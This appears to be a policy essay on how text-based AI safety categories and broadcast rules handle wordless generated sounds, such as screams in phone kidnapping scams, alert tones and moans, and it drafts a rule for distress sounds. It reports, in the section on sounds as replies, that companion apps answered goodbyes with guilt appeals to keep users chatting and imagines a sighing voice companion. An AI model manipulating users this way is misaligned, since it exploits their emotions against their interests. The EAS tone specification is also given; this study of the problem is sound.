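In a *virtual kidnapping*, a caller pretends to have seized someone's relative and demands a ransom. The fraud is much older than generative AI. *FBI warns Californians to not fall for a female caller* (Jakobs, 2017) reports that police had known of it for at least two decades. Many of the callers were prisoners in Mexico who had bribed guards for mobile phones. From 2015 they called in English and no longer chose particular targets, such as doctors.

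A wordless scream can do much to convince the target of a phone scam that a relative has been kidnapped. In KQED's *As Mexico Phone Kidnapping Scam Grows, FBI Launches 'Operation Hang Up'*, a Los Angeles woman, Sara, recalls first hearing a woman's terrified screaming. Sara told the voice to calm down because she couldn't understand it, and then said one of her daughters' names. The caller didn't need to know that she had a daughter or to copy the daughter's voice, because Sara herself supplied the identity.

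The caller then has to keep the victim from checking. The FBI says in Fox News' *FBI warns of virtual kidnapping scams* that success depends on "speed and fear", because the criminals have only a short time before the victim works out the truth or the authorities step in. Uncertain listeners already lean towards alarm, and a parent who dismisses a real scream could lose a child.

The FBI has no precise count of these calls because many victims never come forward, Kushner reports in *We Have Your Daughter*. An FBI investigation that began in 2013 identified at least 80 recipients in several American states, and an official put the number of calls to the United States in the thousands. The first federal prosecution came only in July 2017, when a grand jury indicted a Houston woman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* (2017).

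The best-known case involving AI is the scam call to Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother who testified to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) page lists her as the victim of a deepfake kidnapping scam. Courthouse News reported that she answered the unknown number because such calls can come from a hospital or a doctor. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *AI kidnapping scam targets Arizona mother*, she says she heard her daughter "sobbing and crying" and saying "mom", and had no doubt who it was. According to The Independent, the voice also said, "Mom, I messed up."

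DeStefano's testimony is strong evidence of what a parent can come to believe, but weaker evidence about the technology, because a listener can't tell from a sob how it was produced, and the older calls worked with strangers' voices. The sobs also came with words, as did the cries in ABC15's *FBI warns public of 'Virtual Kidnapping' scammers*, where another Arizona woman describes a girl in the background yelling as if under torture and pleading with her mother. It is hard to say how much the wordless sounds contributed in either case.

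Officials treat cloned voices as a new stage of the fraud. AMBER Advocate, a publication on missing and abducted children, reports that older calls used generic recordings of screaming and didn't always succeed, while newer ones copy a relative's voice from a few seconds of speech on social media. Criminals also fake images, and the FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) warns mainly of doctored photographs sent with text messages. The bureau also asks people who report these crimes to include any audio recordings or voicemails, according to Lynch (2026). Such recordings could show how many calls contain generated voices and how many use an old clip of someone screaming.

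False beliefs can also hurt people who never hear the sound that caused them. Hutiri and colleagues describe *swatting*, in which anonymous callers use synthetic voices to report invented emergencies. Police have closed schools over bogus bomb threats and forced their way into innocent people's homes. These cases involve speech, but adding generated gunfire in the background would probably make such a call more convincing, though this is an inference.

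A bang can cause a panic even when nobody intends to deceive. In August 2019, crowds fled Times Square in New York after people mistook a backfiring motorcycle for gunfire. A generated gunshot played through a loudspeaker could plausibly do the same, depending on where and how loudly it was played. A siren is usually less frightening, but it can make drivers pull over or send people out of a building. Frequent fake alarms may also teach people to ignore real ones. Many legal systems punish people who raise false alarms on purpose.

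### Restricted depictions

Some policies restrict a sound because of what it represents, whether or not it upsets or fools anyone. *AudioGuard* (2026), a paper on safety filters for audio, lists risks that a transcript can miss, including harmful sounds without speech, such as sexual sounds, screams of distress and the noise of someone handling a weapon. The researchers collected examples for a test set from public sources and sound-effect libraries, and mixed some of them with speech.

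The list is evidence of what safety researchers think a policy should cover, but not that these sounds have injured anyone. Sound-effect libraries are made largely for films and games, so many of the same clips must have had harmless uses. A reviewer who hears a pistol being loaded can't tell whether the sound comes from a crime drama or is part of a threat.

People usually argue for restricting a depiction because of its audience, the people it depicts, or what it encourages. Sexual sounds are a familiar example of the first concern. Adults may choose to hear them, but a child who uses the same product hasn't made that choice, and neither has a colleague who receives them at work. The concern is about consent and setting, so a developer doesn't need proof of psychological injury to take it seriously.

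Sounds of torture raise the second concern. Each new copy of a real recording exposes the victim's suffering to more strangers. A synthetic version has no such victim unless it imitates someone. It may still be cruel, for instance if a user makes it to taunt survivors, but then the harm comes from the taunt. A radio play about a dictatorship could use the same sound to make listeners sympathise with prisoners.

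The third concern, that depictions make real violence seem acceptable or attractive, is the most speculative for wordless sound. A few seconds of screaming contain no argument or instructions. A long recording that presents suffering as entertainment might have some influence, but the distress of journalists and investigators is not evidence of this, because being upset by a sound is nearly the opposite of learning to enjoy it.

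### Sounds that seem to come from someone

A sound can do a different kind of damage when people connect it to a particular person. A scream gives listeners fewer clues to who is making it than a sentence does, because it contains no accent, vocabulary or habits of speech. A familiar voice may still feel unmistakable, and DeStefano told senators that a loved one's voice is "as unique as a fingerprint".

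A scream carries some information about who produced it. In a 2019 experiment, Engelberg and colleagues played pairs of screams and asked listeners whether one person or two had produced them. Listeners did better than chance. But recognising a daughter's scream is harder than telling two unfamiliar screams apart, and few parents have heard their teenage child scream in terror, so most have little to compare a fake with.

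Listeners often identify a speaker from context rather than from the voice itself. Sara mistook a stranger's voice for her daughter's. A caption that attributes a moan to a politician could persuade people even if the voice were only roughly similar. A developer who checks whether generated audio matches a known voice would miss both cases, because the false identification comes from the listener's assumption or the caption.

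Hutiri and colleagues point out that impersonation is rarely the only harm in an incident, and that the person impersonated is rarely the only victim. People use impersonation for trolling and political influence as well as fraud. In one of their cases, a social media channel used synthetic voices of dead children to narrate the children's own murders. These voices used words, but the case shows that a copied voice can cause harm even when its audience knows the speaker can't be real. A generated sob in a dead child's voice would raise much the same objection.

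Sounds that seem to come from children deserve separate treatment even when no one can identify the child. Dubberley and colleagues found that footage of children in distress affected many reviewers especially strongly, including some who had no children. A child's cry is therefore a powerful way to frighten an adult, but it also has ordinary uses in family films and nurse training.

*AudioGuard* also covers combinations of voice and content that are unsafe even when neither is unsafe alone. The paper's example is a child's voice with sexual content. The voice's apparent age is enough to decide such a case, and a policy shouldn't require evidence that a listener was deceived or distressed. Wordless sound is difficult to review because reviewers must judge age without any help from what the speaker says.

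### Sounds as replies

The meaning of a sound in conversation depends on what came before it. A laugh after a joke is friendly, but the same laugh after a user admits to a relapse may sound like mockery. In Kamiloğlu's diary study, people found laughter less acceptable where one person had power over another. A user asking an assistant for help with something shameful may feel similarly exposed.

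Small sounds can mislead too. When GPT-Live murmurs "mhmm", most people will take it to mean that it is listening, but someone describing a plot against them could take it as agreement. A written assistant can't make this mistake while the user is mid-sentence. It would make sense for safety tests on psychosis and mania to score these murmurs as well as spoken replies.

A companion product could also use sounds to keep people talking. If it sighs whenever the user says goodnight, the user may feel guilty and stay. The nearest evidence is about text. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps often answered a goodbye with guilt or another emotional appeal, and that such messages kept people chatting longer. A sigh might work better than a written plea because it is harder to ignore, or worse because it is vaguer.

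Researchers could settle fairly easily whether a voice companion's sighs manipulate people. They could randomly assign people to a companion that sighs when they say goodbye or to one that answers in the same words without the sigh, then compare how long people stay and whether they feel pressured. Until someone has such results, claims about manipulative sighs are conjecture, but the hazard is plausible enough for a developer to test for it before release.

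Here the AI system itself is the speaker, so the developer has more control than in the other cases. The developer can examine the whole exchange, including what the user last said and when the sound occurred, and doesn't have to guess what a customer will do with a downloaded file.

### One scream in five places

Suppose a text-to-audio model produces a ten-second, wordless scream that sounds like an adult in terror, and a sound designer puts it in a horror film. The audience has chosen to be frightened and knows that nobody is in danger, so the scream deceives no one. The remaining concerns are that it could be too loud, unsuitable for the film's age rating, or a copy of an actor's voice made without permission.

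A criminal plays the same file down the phone to a parent. The volume hardly matters here, and neither does the quality, because a bad line hides flaws. The parent may believe their child is in danger and pay a ransom. Cloning the child's voice would probably help the criminal, but Sara's experience suggests that a stranger's scream can be enough. This setting has the clearest record of harm, although most of that record predates generated sound.

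If a student plays a frightening recording through a speaker in a school corridor, some people will assume that an attack has begun because they can't see the source. The fright may pass in a minute, but the greater danger is that people may react by running down a crowded staircase or calling armed police. The same recording would cause much less trouble during a rehearsal in the school's theatre.

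Suppose someone sends a scream as a voice message to a former partner every night for a week. After the first message, the recipient knows that no one is hurt, so deception is no longer the main problem. The distress comes from the repetition and from the sender's evident wish to frighten. If the scream resembles the recipient's own voice, it may also amount to a threat. A reviewer who hears only one of the messages could easily dismiss it as a prank.

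Finally, a voice assistant replies with the scream when a user describes a car accident. The user may be startled, feel mocked, or stop asking for help. The same reply would be welcome in a horror game the user had started. This harm doesn't require malice, because a model that has learned to react expressively could choose the wrong reaction.

A waveform classifier would give the file the same label in all five places. The developer could check the conversation that led to the assistant's reply, but for the other four it would normally have only the original request. The sound designer, the criminal, the student and the former partner could all have typed "a terrified scream, ten seconds".

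## Writing the rules: testing text harm categories on sounds

A developer who needs rules for sounds like the scream can start from the harm categories that several organisations publish for text. To see how well these categories cover sounds, the developer can apply each definition literally to the same few sounds, as a newly hired reviewer might.

The six test sounds are a moan, a scream of pain, a gunshot, a siren, mocking laughter and a child's cry. Each lasts a few seconds, contains no words and has no caption. We assume that reviewers agree on what they are hearing. In practice they may not, especially with the moan, but the assumption lets us test only whether the wording of the text categories fits the sounds.

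### OpenAI's moderation categories

OpenAI offers developers a free classifier that scores content from 0 to 1 on each of 13 harm categories. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to the classifier, the model current in August 2026 accepts text and images but "doesn't classify audio", so developers can't submit any of the six sounds. The category definitions are still worth testing because other companies may borrow them for their own policies and OpenAI could extend them to audio later. Six of the 13 categories already apply to both text and images, with the same wording for each.

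Harassment is content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". This wording excludes mocking laughter, because laughter contains no language. The related category for threats has the same gap, because it covers only harassment that also includes violence or serious harm. If a man sends his former wife the sound of a gunshot every night, he is threatening her, but a reviewer who applied the rules literally would find no harassing language and so would never consider the threat category.

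The definition of hate covers content that expresses hate based on race, disability and several other characteristics, and doesn't mention language. Football crowds, for example, have expressed racial hate without words for decades by making monkey noises at Black players. OpenAI adds that hateful content about groups without this protection, such as chess players, counts as harassment. A jeer at chess players therefore belongs under harassment but isn't covered, because it has no words. This omission is probably accidental, since both categories accept only text and nobody had to consider a jeer.

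The violence category covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". A scream of pain could fit, depending on what "depicts" means. A photograph of a beating shows the beating, but someone who hears a scream hears only a reaction and has to guess the cause, which could be torture or childbirth. A strict reviewer would say that the scream depicts pain, which isn't on the list, and a more generous one would accept it as a sign of injury. The gunshot raises the same problem, because it could come from a murder or a shooting range. The siren depicts a vehicle, and a child's cry usually means that the child is hungry or tired.

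The sexual category covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", so whether it covers the moan depends on the moan's purpose. The user's request often shows that purpose, but the recording can't. None of the six sounds falls under OpenAI's categories for illicit acts, which cover advice and instructions.

No category covers deception itself. Only the violence category might catch a scream meant for a fake kidnapping call, and it would catch a horror film's scream for the same reason. In a similar example from OpenAI's guide, the classifier gives a single frame from a war film a violence score of 0.86 and flags it. This applies the definition correctly, since war films depict violence. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

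Low scores can also mislead. If a developer submits only an image, the seven text-only categories return a score of 0 because the model didn't check them. Sound could cause the same misunderstanding on a larger scale. Someone who checks a generated video by submitting its frames and a transcript might get low scores in every category, even if the soundtrack is all screaming. OpenAI's more recent work hasn't filled this gap either, because the child-safety classifier that OpenAI (2026) described in November is for images.

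### AILuminate and Llama Guard

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI systems, runs AILuminate, a benchmark of how well chatbots resist requests for harmful content. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the benchmark's 12 hazard categories. Most of these definitions depend on what a response helps someone do. A chatbot may describe a murder, for example, but must not "enable, encourage, or endorse" one.

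A scream of pain or a gunshot passes this test when it comes without context, because at most it depicts violence. Context can reverse the result. The category for nonviolent crimes includes fraud, threats, intimidation and psychological abuse, so a system enables a crime if it makes a scream for a fake kidnapping or a siren for someone impersonating the police. AILuminate's wording therefore covers the scam call, which OpenAI's covers only by accident, but a reviewer can't apply AILuminate's wording without knowing the sound's purpose.

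"Encourage" also works well for sounds an assistant makes in conversation. If a user describes a plan to hurt themselves and the assistant responds with a delighted laugh, most people would call the laugh encouragement, even though it contains no words.

Elsewhere, the definitions show that their writers had words and pictures in mind. The category for sex-related crimes includes sexual harassment that is "physical, verbal, or visual". A moan sent to a colleague is none of these if "verbal" means "in words". The list only gives examples, so one reviewer could still include the moan, while another could reasonably leave it out.

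Whether mocking laughter violates the rule depends on its target. Ghosh and colleagues prohibit responses that demean people for sensitive personal characteristics, but allow those that do so for profession, politics or criminal history. Laughter at someone's stammer would probably violate the rule, but laughter at a senator's speech would not. This limit is deliberate and also applies to written insults, so a developer who wants to forbid all demeaning laughter would need a stricter policy than the one for text.

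The instructions for reviewers matter as much as the definitions. Ghosh and colleagues tell reviewers to assume benign intent when a prompt or response is truly ambiguous, and to flag borderline cases for further review. This is sensible for text because most written answers are fairly clear. But wordless sounds are ambiguous most of the time, so reviewers who followed the instruction would pass nearly all of the six sounds. They may use the prompt as context, but this helps much less when a live assistant makes a sound unprompted than when a user has typed a request.

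Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, is a classifier that checks users' prompts and models' responses. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* (2025) lists 14 categories, based largely on those of MLCommons, and gives text and images as the only inputs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes a longer set of descriptions that developers can edit and add to the classifier's instructions.

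The two versions would treat some sounds differently. NVIDIA's page defines sexual content as responses that "contain erotica", a word people mostly use for writing and pictures. Meta's longer version includes "explicit depictions of sex acts", which could cover a recorded moan if a reviewer considers it explicit. NVIDIA's version is clearer about the gunshot sent as a threat, because it lists threats and intimidation among non-violent crimes. Meta's examples are financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes, though Meta notes that the list is incomplete.

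The table gives the closest category for each sound and the condition it would have to meet.

| Sound | OpenAI moderation | AILuminate | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moan | Sexual, if meant to arouse | Sexual content, if it counts as pornography | Sexual content, if it counts as erotica or an explicit depiction |
| Scream of pain | Violence, if a scream can depict an injury | Nonviolent crimes, if it helps a fraud or threat | Same as AILuminate |
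| Gunshot | Violence, if it suggests that someone is being shot | Nonviolent crimes, if it serves as a threat | Same, though Meta's longer version doesn't name threats |
| Siren | None | Nonviolent crimes, if it helps a fraud | Same as AILuminate |
| Mocking laughter | Hate, if aimed at a protected group; otherwise none | Hate, if it demeans people for a sensitive characteristic | Same as AILuminate |
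| Child's cry | Violence, if it suggests an injury | Nonviolent crimes, if it helps a fraud or threat | Same as AILuminate |

Every entry is conditional except OpenAI's "none" for the siren, and listening again rarely tells a reviewer whether the condition is met. OpenAI's conditions mostly concern what the sound represents, while those of the other two concern what someone will do with it. Rules based on what a sound represents will tend to restrict films, while rules based on its use will tend to miss criminals who don't reveal their plans.

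MLCommons is extending its tests, but not yet to wordless sound. It says its current suite covers text prompts and combinations of text and images, and work on generating images from text is in development. *Expanding AILuminate* describes research on languages and cultures in Asia and the Pacific, with a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text with images. The researchers are adapting the 12 hazards to each region instead of only translating them, since ideas of harm differ. Sound would need similar adaptation, because a reviewer still wouldn't know what to do with a jeer if the definition only replaced "text" with "audio".

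### A taxonomy built for audio

*AudioGuard* starts from audio, drawing on the public safety policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom, WhatsApp, Discord and Twitch. It uses a language model to help extract rules that a platform could enforce, then merges them into one taxonomy, which is the basis for its classifier and benchmark.

Their taxonomy describes a recording in two ways. One set of labels is for the transcript and has 15 kinds of risk, among them hate, harassment, fraud, violence and sexual content. The other is for the sound itself. It includes labels for child voices and for more than 6,000 public figures, as well as six groups of harmful sound events:

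- gunfire and explosions
- distress
- sexual sounds
- breaking and forced entry
- violence and struggle
- crashes

Four of the six test sounds have an obvious category. The scream and the child's cry belong under distress, the gunshot under gunfire, and the moan under sexual sounds if it is sexual. These labels are clearly better than the text categories because reviewers can apply them without first deciding whether a scream "depicts" anything.

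The sound events do not include mocking laughter. The taxonomy applies its harassment and hate labels only to transcripts, so it covers spoken insults but not jeers, sarcastic sighs, slow clapping or the monkey noises from the football stadium. These sounds are hard to include because a demeaning laugh can sound similar to an ordinary one, and a "laughter" group that contained every laugh would be useless for safety.

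The taxonomy has no group for sirens or other alarms either. The paper mentions sirens in films as harmless content that a filter should not block, which is fair for films but leaves out false alarms. The taxonomy also has no group for sounds that are wrong only as replies, such as an approving murmur in reply to someone describing a delusion.

Some of these gaps may come from the method, which includes a harm in the taxonomy only if some platform has written a rule about it. Those platforms mostly deal with recordings and conversations that people produce themselves. A platform like Twitch can see who receives a sound and how they react, while a company that generates sound files sees the request and usually learns nothing after delivering the file. It may therefore need rules that no streaming service would think to write.

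### Stretch the old categories, add new ones, or regulate use

Some people would keep the existing categories and read them broadly. They argue that fraud committed with a sob is still fraud, so a separate list for sound would duplicate work and create inconsistencies. OpenAI has already applied its definition of violence to pictures without rewriting it. No list can anticipate every case, either. When OpenAI reorganised its guidance for model behaviour around five broad values in October, it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A request for a jeer is one such situation.

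But broad reading can't repair every definition. A reviewer who applies "harassing language" to laughter has to ignore the word "language", and the next reviewer may not. Read broadly, other definitions would prohibit legitimate uses. If every convincing sound of violence or pain counts as a violation, the rules would prohibit the screams in a horror film, the thousands of gunshots a war game needs, and the groans that nurses need when they train with simulated patients. Psychologists would lose a useful tool too, since a generator could in principle vary the roughness of a scream without changing its pitch, which they can't ask a frightened person to do.

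When a harm category is extended to a new medium, its definition may carry over better than the classifier that applies it. In Meta's tests of Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, the classifier caught 69% of unsafe responses in English text but 41% in conversations with a single image. The image test may have been harder, but developers still shouldn't assume that a category works for sound because it has worked for text.

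One reason to give sounds their own categories is that people collect examples, train classifiers and report failures for the categories on their list, so a harm without a category tends to go unmeasured. Separate labels also suit listeners, who agree more readily that a sound is a scream than on what caused it. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process speech, similarly separates risks in what someone says from risks that depend on the audio. *VoxSafeBench* found that models can detect that a speaker is a child and still fail to adjust their answers. This evidence concerns speech, but it suggests that safety training based on content alone can miss information in the voice.

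A policy will block the wrong things if it confuses a kind of sound, such as gunfire, with a kind of harm, such as fraud. A developer who banned all six of *AudioGuard*'s sound-event groups would prevent many scams, but would also block most action films and many games. The paper's examples of harmless but suspicious content include news reports, history, entertainment and safety training, but not medical simulation or psychological experiments. A developer who tested only on such examples might never notice that the policy had stopped a hospital's training software from working.

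Others would regulate only what people do with a sound, because the same scream can be used in a film or a scam. Restricting generators may also achieve little while sound libraries sell screams cheaply. Ghosh and colleagues use a related argument for text when they allow chatbots to give general information that anyone could find with a search engine. This approach would restrict filmmakers, game studios and researchers the least, because they could generate any sound and would be held responsible only for how they used it.

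Its weakness is timing, because a rule that takes effect after the ransom is paid does little to help the victim of a fake kidnapping. A generator can also produce sounds that a sound library can't offer, such as a scream in the voice of a particular person's daughter. The developer could try to solve the timing problem by asking every user to prove a legitimate purpose, but that would remove much of the advantage. A film studio can show a contract and a university laboratory can show an ethics approval, but a teenager making a horror game at home has neither.

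Regulating use works much better for live assistants, because the developer can check the conversation as it happens.

These positions can be reconciled because they address different questions. Reviewers can use sound categories to decide which clips need a closer look, existing harm categories to identify reasons for refusing, and the request and conversation to judge whether those reasons apply. A policy should give the most weight to how a sound is used, since its use usually causes the harm. The main exception is sexual content involving a child's voice, which a policy should forbid whatever the user's purpose.

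### A draft rule for distress sounds

A company that offers both a text-to-audio model and a voice assistant might write the following rule for distress sounds.

1. *Scope.* This rule covers any wordless sound that at least three of twelve reviewers hear as a person in pain, fear or grief. It applies to voices of any age. Separate rules cover sexual sounds and child safety, and they take priority over this one.
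2. *Default.* The system may produce distress sounds, and users don't have to give a reason for wanting one.
3. *Prohibited uses.* The system must refuse if the request or the conversation indicates that someone intends to use the sound (a) to make a person believe that somebody is in real danger, (b) to frighten, threaten or humiliate a particular person, or (c) to imitate a real person who hasn't given permission.
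4. *Replies.* The assistant must not make a distress sound in response to a user's account of real suffering, unless the user has asked for one.
5. *Exceptions.* Clauses 3(a) and 3(b) don't apply when the person being deceived or frightened is a character in a story or game. Clause 3(a) also doesn't apply to drills and experiments if everyone likely to hear the sound has agreed in advance that they may hear simulated emergencies.
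6. *Context.* Before deciding on clauses 3 to 5, a reviewer needs the request, the earlier conversation, any voice sample the user supplied, and whether the product delivers the sound as a file, in conversation or over a phone line. A reviewer who has only the recording may decide whether it falls within the scope, but nothing more.

The threshold in the first clause is low on purpose. Listeners often mistake joyful screams for frightened ones, so the clause will cover some cheering by football fans. The second clause still allows these sounds unless there is evidence of a prohibited use. A higher threshold would exclude more of the cheering, but it would also exclude some ambiguous sobs that could fool a parent.

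The exception for fiction extends one that Ghosh and colleagues make for text, which allows a character to encourage a robbery even though the chatbot itself may not. Imitating a real person still requires permission in fiction, so a studio can't copy an actor's scream just because the scene is made up. The rule doesn't include a volume limit, which the developer can set for all sounds.

Suppose a user asks the text-to-audio model for "a teenage girl sobbing, muffled, as if down a bad phone line", with no other context. A sound designer could use this in a thriller about a kidnapping, and a criminal could use it to deceive someone. Under the draft rule, the model should produce it, because a phone effect is a normal request in film and radio and nothing indicates that anyone will be deceived. Some criminals will get the sound this way, but refusing would stop few of them, because they can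 easily find a recording, and it would fail every honest sound designer who asked.

The answer changes if the user uploads a clip of a neighbour's daughter and asks for a match, because clause 3(c) then applies. It could also change with the product. A company whose assistant phones strangers could reasonably ban distress sounds from those calls, since a film crew doesn't need them there and the people who answer cannot know that the sobs are fake.

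In the other borderline case, a hospital trainer wants to play a child's cry of pain from an empty room during a night shift, to test how quickly the nurses respond. The nurses have agreed to unannounced drills. The trainer intends to make them believe that a child is in danger, so clause 3(a) would forbid the sound if there were no exception for drills. But the exception requires the agreement of everyone likely to hear the sound, and on a working ward that includes patients and visiting parents. So the system should refuse and suggest holding the drill in a part of the hospital where only the nurses would hear the cry.

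## Rules that already govern wordless sound

The draft rule for distress sounds requires reviewers to judge what a user intends. Some existing laws on wordless sound require much less judgement. The strictest protects the tones that introduce emergency broadcasts in the United States. Regulators have defined these tones by their frequencies in hertz, and a television network that uses them in a joke for three seconds can be fined half a million dollars.

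### A sound defined by its frequencies

The Emergency Alert System (EAS) carries official warnings of tornadoes, child abductions and other dangers over American radio and television. A federal regulation, 47 CFR 11.45, forbids anyone to transmit its codes or its "Attention Signal" except in a real emergency, an authorised test or a few other cases, such as official public service announcements. According to FindLaw's *Prohibition of false or deceptive EAS transmissions* (2025), the ban extends to any "recording or simulation" of the codes or signal. A station must email the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, within 24 hours of discovering that it has sent a false alert.

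eCFR's *EAS protocol*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, specifies the Attention Signal as two tones, at 853 and 960 hertz, that play together for 8 to 25 seconds. If the tones are equally strong, their sum is

sin(2π·853*t*) + sin(2π·960*t*) = 2 cos(2π·53.5*t*) · sin(2π·906.5*t*)

The result behaves like a single 906.5-hertz tone whose loudness peaks 107 times a second, the difference between the two frequencies. That rate is in the range that makes a scream sound rough, which may be one reason the signal is hard to ignore.

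The header codes come before the Attention Signal and sound like short bursts of harsh buzzing. They encode data as a rapid sequence of two other tones, at 2083.3 and 1562.5 hertz. Each tone in the sequence lasts 1.92 milliseconds, which is four complete cycles of the higher tone or three of the lower. The codes identify the sender, the danger, the area and the duration of the warning. They are a borderline case of wordless sound because they spell out letters, such as TOR for a tornado warning, that nobody could read by ear.

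Equipment at other stations reads them, so a copied recording can set off a false alert or block a real one, as well as frighten people.

Software can easily detect tones at known frequencies. Simulations are harder to detect because the FCC defines them by how they sound to people. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023) counts as a simulation any sound that "an average listener could reasonably mistake" for the real codes or signal. The definition excludes bells, police and fire sirens, and other general alarms. A comedy can therefore use a siren but not a three-second imitation of the alert.

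Fox did the latter in November 2021, in a humorous advertisement for a football game, using a tone from a YouTube video. Members of the production team reviewed the advertisement and asked for no changes. Fox then broadcast it on 18 of its own stations and sent it to 190 affiliates. The FCC proposed a fine of $504,000. It didn't matter that the tone was short and the scene was a joke, because the rule has no exception for drama and doesn't require intent to deceive. The FCC's main worry was "alert fatigue", in which people hear the tones so often for trivial reasons that they ignore a real warning.

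A 2018 episode of the CBS sitcom *Young Sheldon* included a tornado warning sound effect, which CBS described as integral to a story about how a family reacts to mortal danger. The producers altered the tone, and the FCC acknowledged their efforts to avoid triggering alert equipment, according to CommLawCenter, a blog by communications lawyers. The altered tone still resembled the real ones, according to TV Technology's *FCC to Fine CBS $272,000 for EAS Violation*, and at least 227 stations carried it. The FCC proposed a fine of $272,000. The ban on simulations matters because a check for exact frequencies might have passed this sound.

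People can also break the rule without noticing the tone. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, describes a media company that agreed to pay $244,952 over three incidents. In one, an employee copied a clip from a theme park's online post into a news story without recognising the alert tone in it, and the story went to hundreds of radio stations. Similarly, an audio model trained on internet recordings could plausibly add the tone to a storm scene because storms and alerts often occur together.

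Fines don't always deter broadcasters from misusing Emergency Alert System tones. The FCC (2024) proposed the statutory maximum fine of $146,976 for ESPN, which had aired a basketball promotion containing the tones six times and had already paid for violations in 2015 and 2021. The ban doesn't stop criminals either. *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio* (Coats, 2026) reports that the FCC's first mandatory security standards for the system follow a series of radio station hijackings.

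The most useful penalty for an AI developer to study involved WSIX-FM in Nashville. After a case of cascading false alerts, its owner agreed to pay $1 million and to delete all real and simulated alert tones from its audio production libraries, TVNewsCheck reports. Most of these penalties punish a broadcast after it happens, but deleting the tones helps prevent another. A generator that can't produce the tones would have the same effect. The regulation doesn't clearly require developers to block them, since it applies to people who transmit the sound or cause its transmission.

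### Sexual sounds and audible violence

Broadcasting regulators judge sexual sounds in context because no frequency distinguishes an indecent moan from a yawn. The FCC treats material as indecent if it depicts or describes sexual or excretory organs or activities in a way that is patently offensive by the community's standards for broadcasting. Stations may not air such material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The definition doesn't mention words or pictures, so a moan could meet it. Officials consider how explicit the material is, how long it dwells on the subject, and whether it seems intended to titillate or shock, so two officials could easily disagree about the same recording.

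The FCC has no comparable rule against violent material. Its hoax rule forbids a station to broadcast false information about a crime or catastrophe, but only if the station knows the information is false, can foresee that the broadcast will cause substantial public harm, and does cause it. Generated gunfire in a fake news report might break this rule, but the FCC would have to show both knowledge and harm, neither of which it has to show for an alert tone.

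British rules cover more of these sounds. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, requires programmes shown before 9 p.m. to limit violence and its after-effects, and to justify them by context. Groans from the next room are an after-effect of violence even if viewers never see a blow. The British code for broadcast advertising also bans radio advertisements from including sounds that are likely to create a safety hazard, for example for drivers. This could apply to a siren, which the American rule on alert tones exempts. The test is what the sound may cause a listener to do, so a siren can be unacceptable on a car radio even if it would be harmless in a cinema.

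Age-rating boards also consider sound. PEGI, which rates video games in much of Europe, reserves its lowest rating, 3, for games without sounds or pictures likely to frighten young children. The British Board of Film Classification considers music and sound effects when it assesses horror. In its summary for *Grand Theft Auto V*, the ESRB, the American games board, noted that some scenes showed no nudity but that players could hear sexual moaning, so it counted the sound itself as sexual content.

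These boards have two advantages over someone who reviews generated clips. They can examine a whole film or game, including the story around each scream, and they can choose between several age ratings instead of only allowing or blocking the work. When a user asks for a single sound effect, a developer can't easily get that context, but it can still set an age limit by making some sounds available only to adults.

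### What company policies cover

Companies that host or generate audio often use definitions written for pictures. Adobe includes "audio or video material" in its main definition of adult content, but defines nudity as "a visual" of certain body parts. A second definition on the same page covers erotic behaviour "in pictures or writing", which leaves out sound.

The inconsistency matters because Adobe allows explicit sexual content only in private storage, and implied sexual content only behind a warning screen. It defines implied content by "sexual positions and movements", which a listener can't see. A reviewer could therefore decide that a moan is adult content but have no clear way to tell where the user may keep it.

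Whether a policy covers wordless sound can depend on a single word. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "non-consensual intimate imagery", while OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) ban "non-consensual intimate content". OpenAI's wording covers sexual sounds generated in a colleague's voice without consent, but Google's, taken literally, does not. Google could still act under another part of its policy, but a colleague who wanted to complain might conclude that the policy offered no help.

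Even audio companies use visual terms in their policies. LANDR, which makes music software, uses the word "nudity" in the child-safety rule of its *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services*. The rule also covers "any material designed to impersonate a minor", which applies to a voice as well as a picture.

The *Usage policy* of Typecast, a text-to-speech company, regulates where a voice is used, so it doesn't have to describe which sounds are prohibited. It forbids customers to use AI-generated voices "in connection with pornography". If a customer has added a sigh to a pornographic film, a reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the sigh itself is sexual. The rule is less helpful when the reviewer receives the sigh as a separate file.

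Under the policy it revised on 9 October 2026, ElevenLabs considers the purpose of the content and the surrounding circumstances when it reviews a possible violation. Attempting to break the policy is also a violation, so a failed request for a prohibited sound can count against the user. The company describes its categories and examples as incomplete, which lets it act on unlisted sounds but gives users less warning of what it will punish.

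ElevenLabs requires government bodies, including the police and courts, to get written approval before using its services, whatever sound they want to generate. A police academy would therefore need permission to generate gunshots for a training exercise, while a games studio could request the same gunshots without it.

### Definitions by sight and by likeness

Long before AI, courts had to decide whether a law that listed visual items also covered sound. In *United States v. Alpers* (1950), prosecutors accused a man of shipping obscene phonograph records. The statute named books, pictures, films and similar items, then added "other matter of indecent character". An appeals court held that it covered only things people could see. The Supreme Court applied it to the records anyway, over a dissent that objected to widening a censorship law by interpretation. Congress added sound recordings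 to the text the same year.

Countries differ on whether their laws against child sexual abuse material cover audio. The main US federal definition requires a "visual depiction", which includes computer-generated images. English law also centres on photographs and other images. Canada's Criminal Code includes certain audio recordings, and Irish law includes audio representations. Material outside one statute may still be illegal under another, such as a law on obscenity or grooming. A company that serves several countries has good reason to prohibit sexual content involving a child in any medium, instead of copying the narrowest definition.

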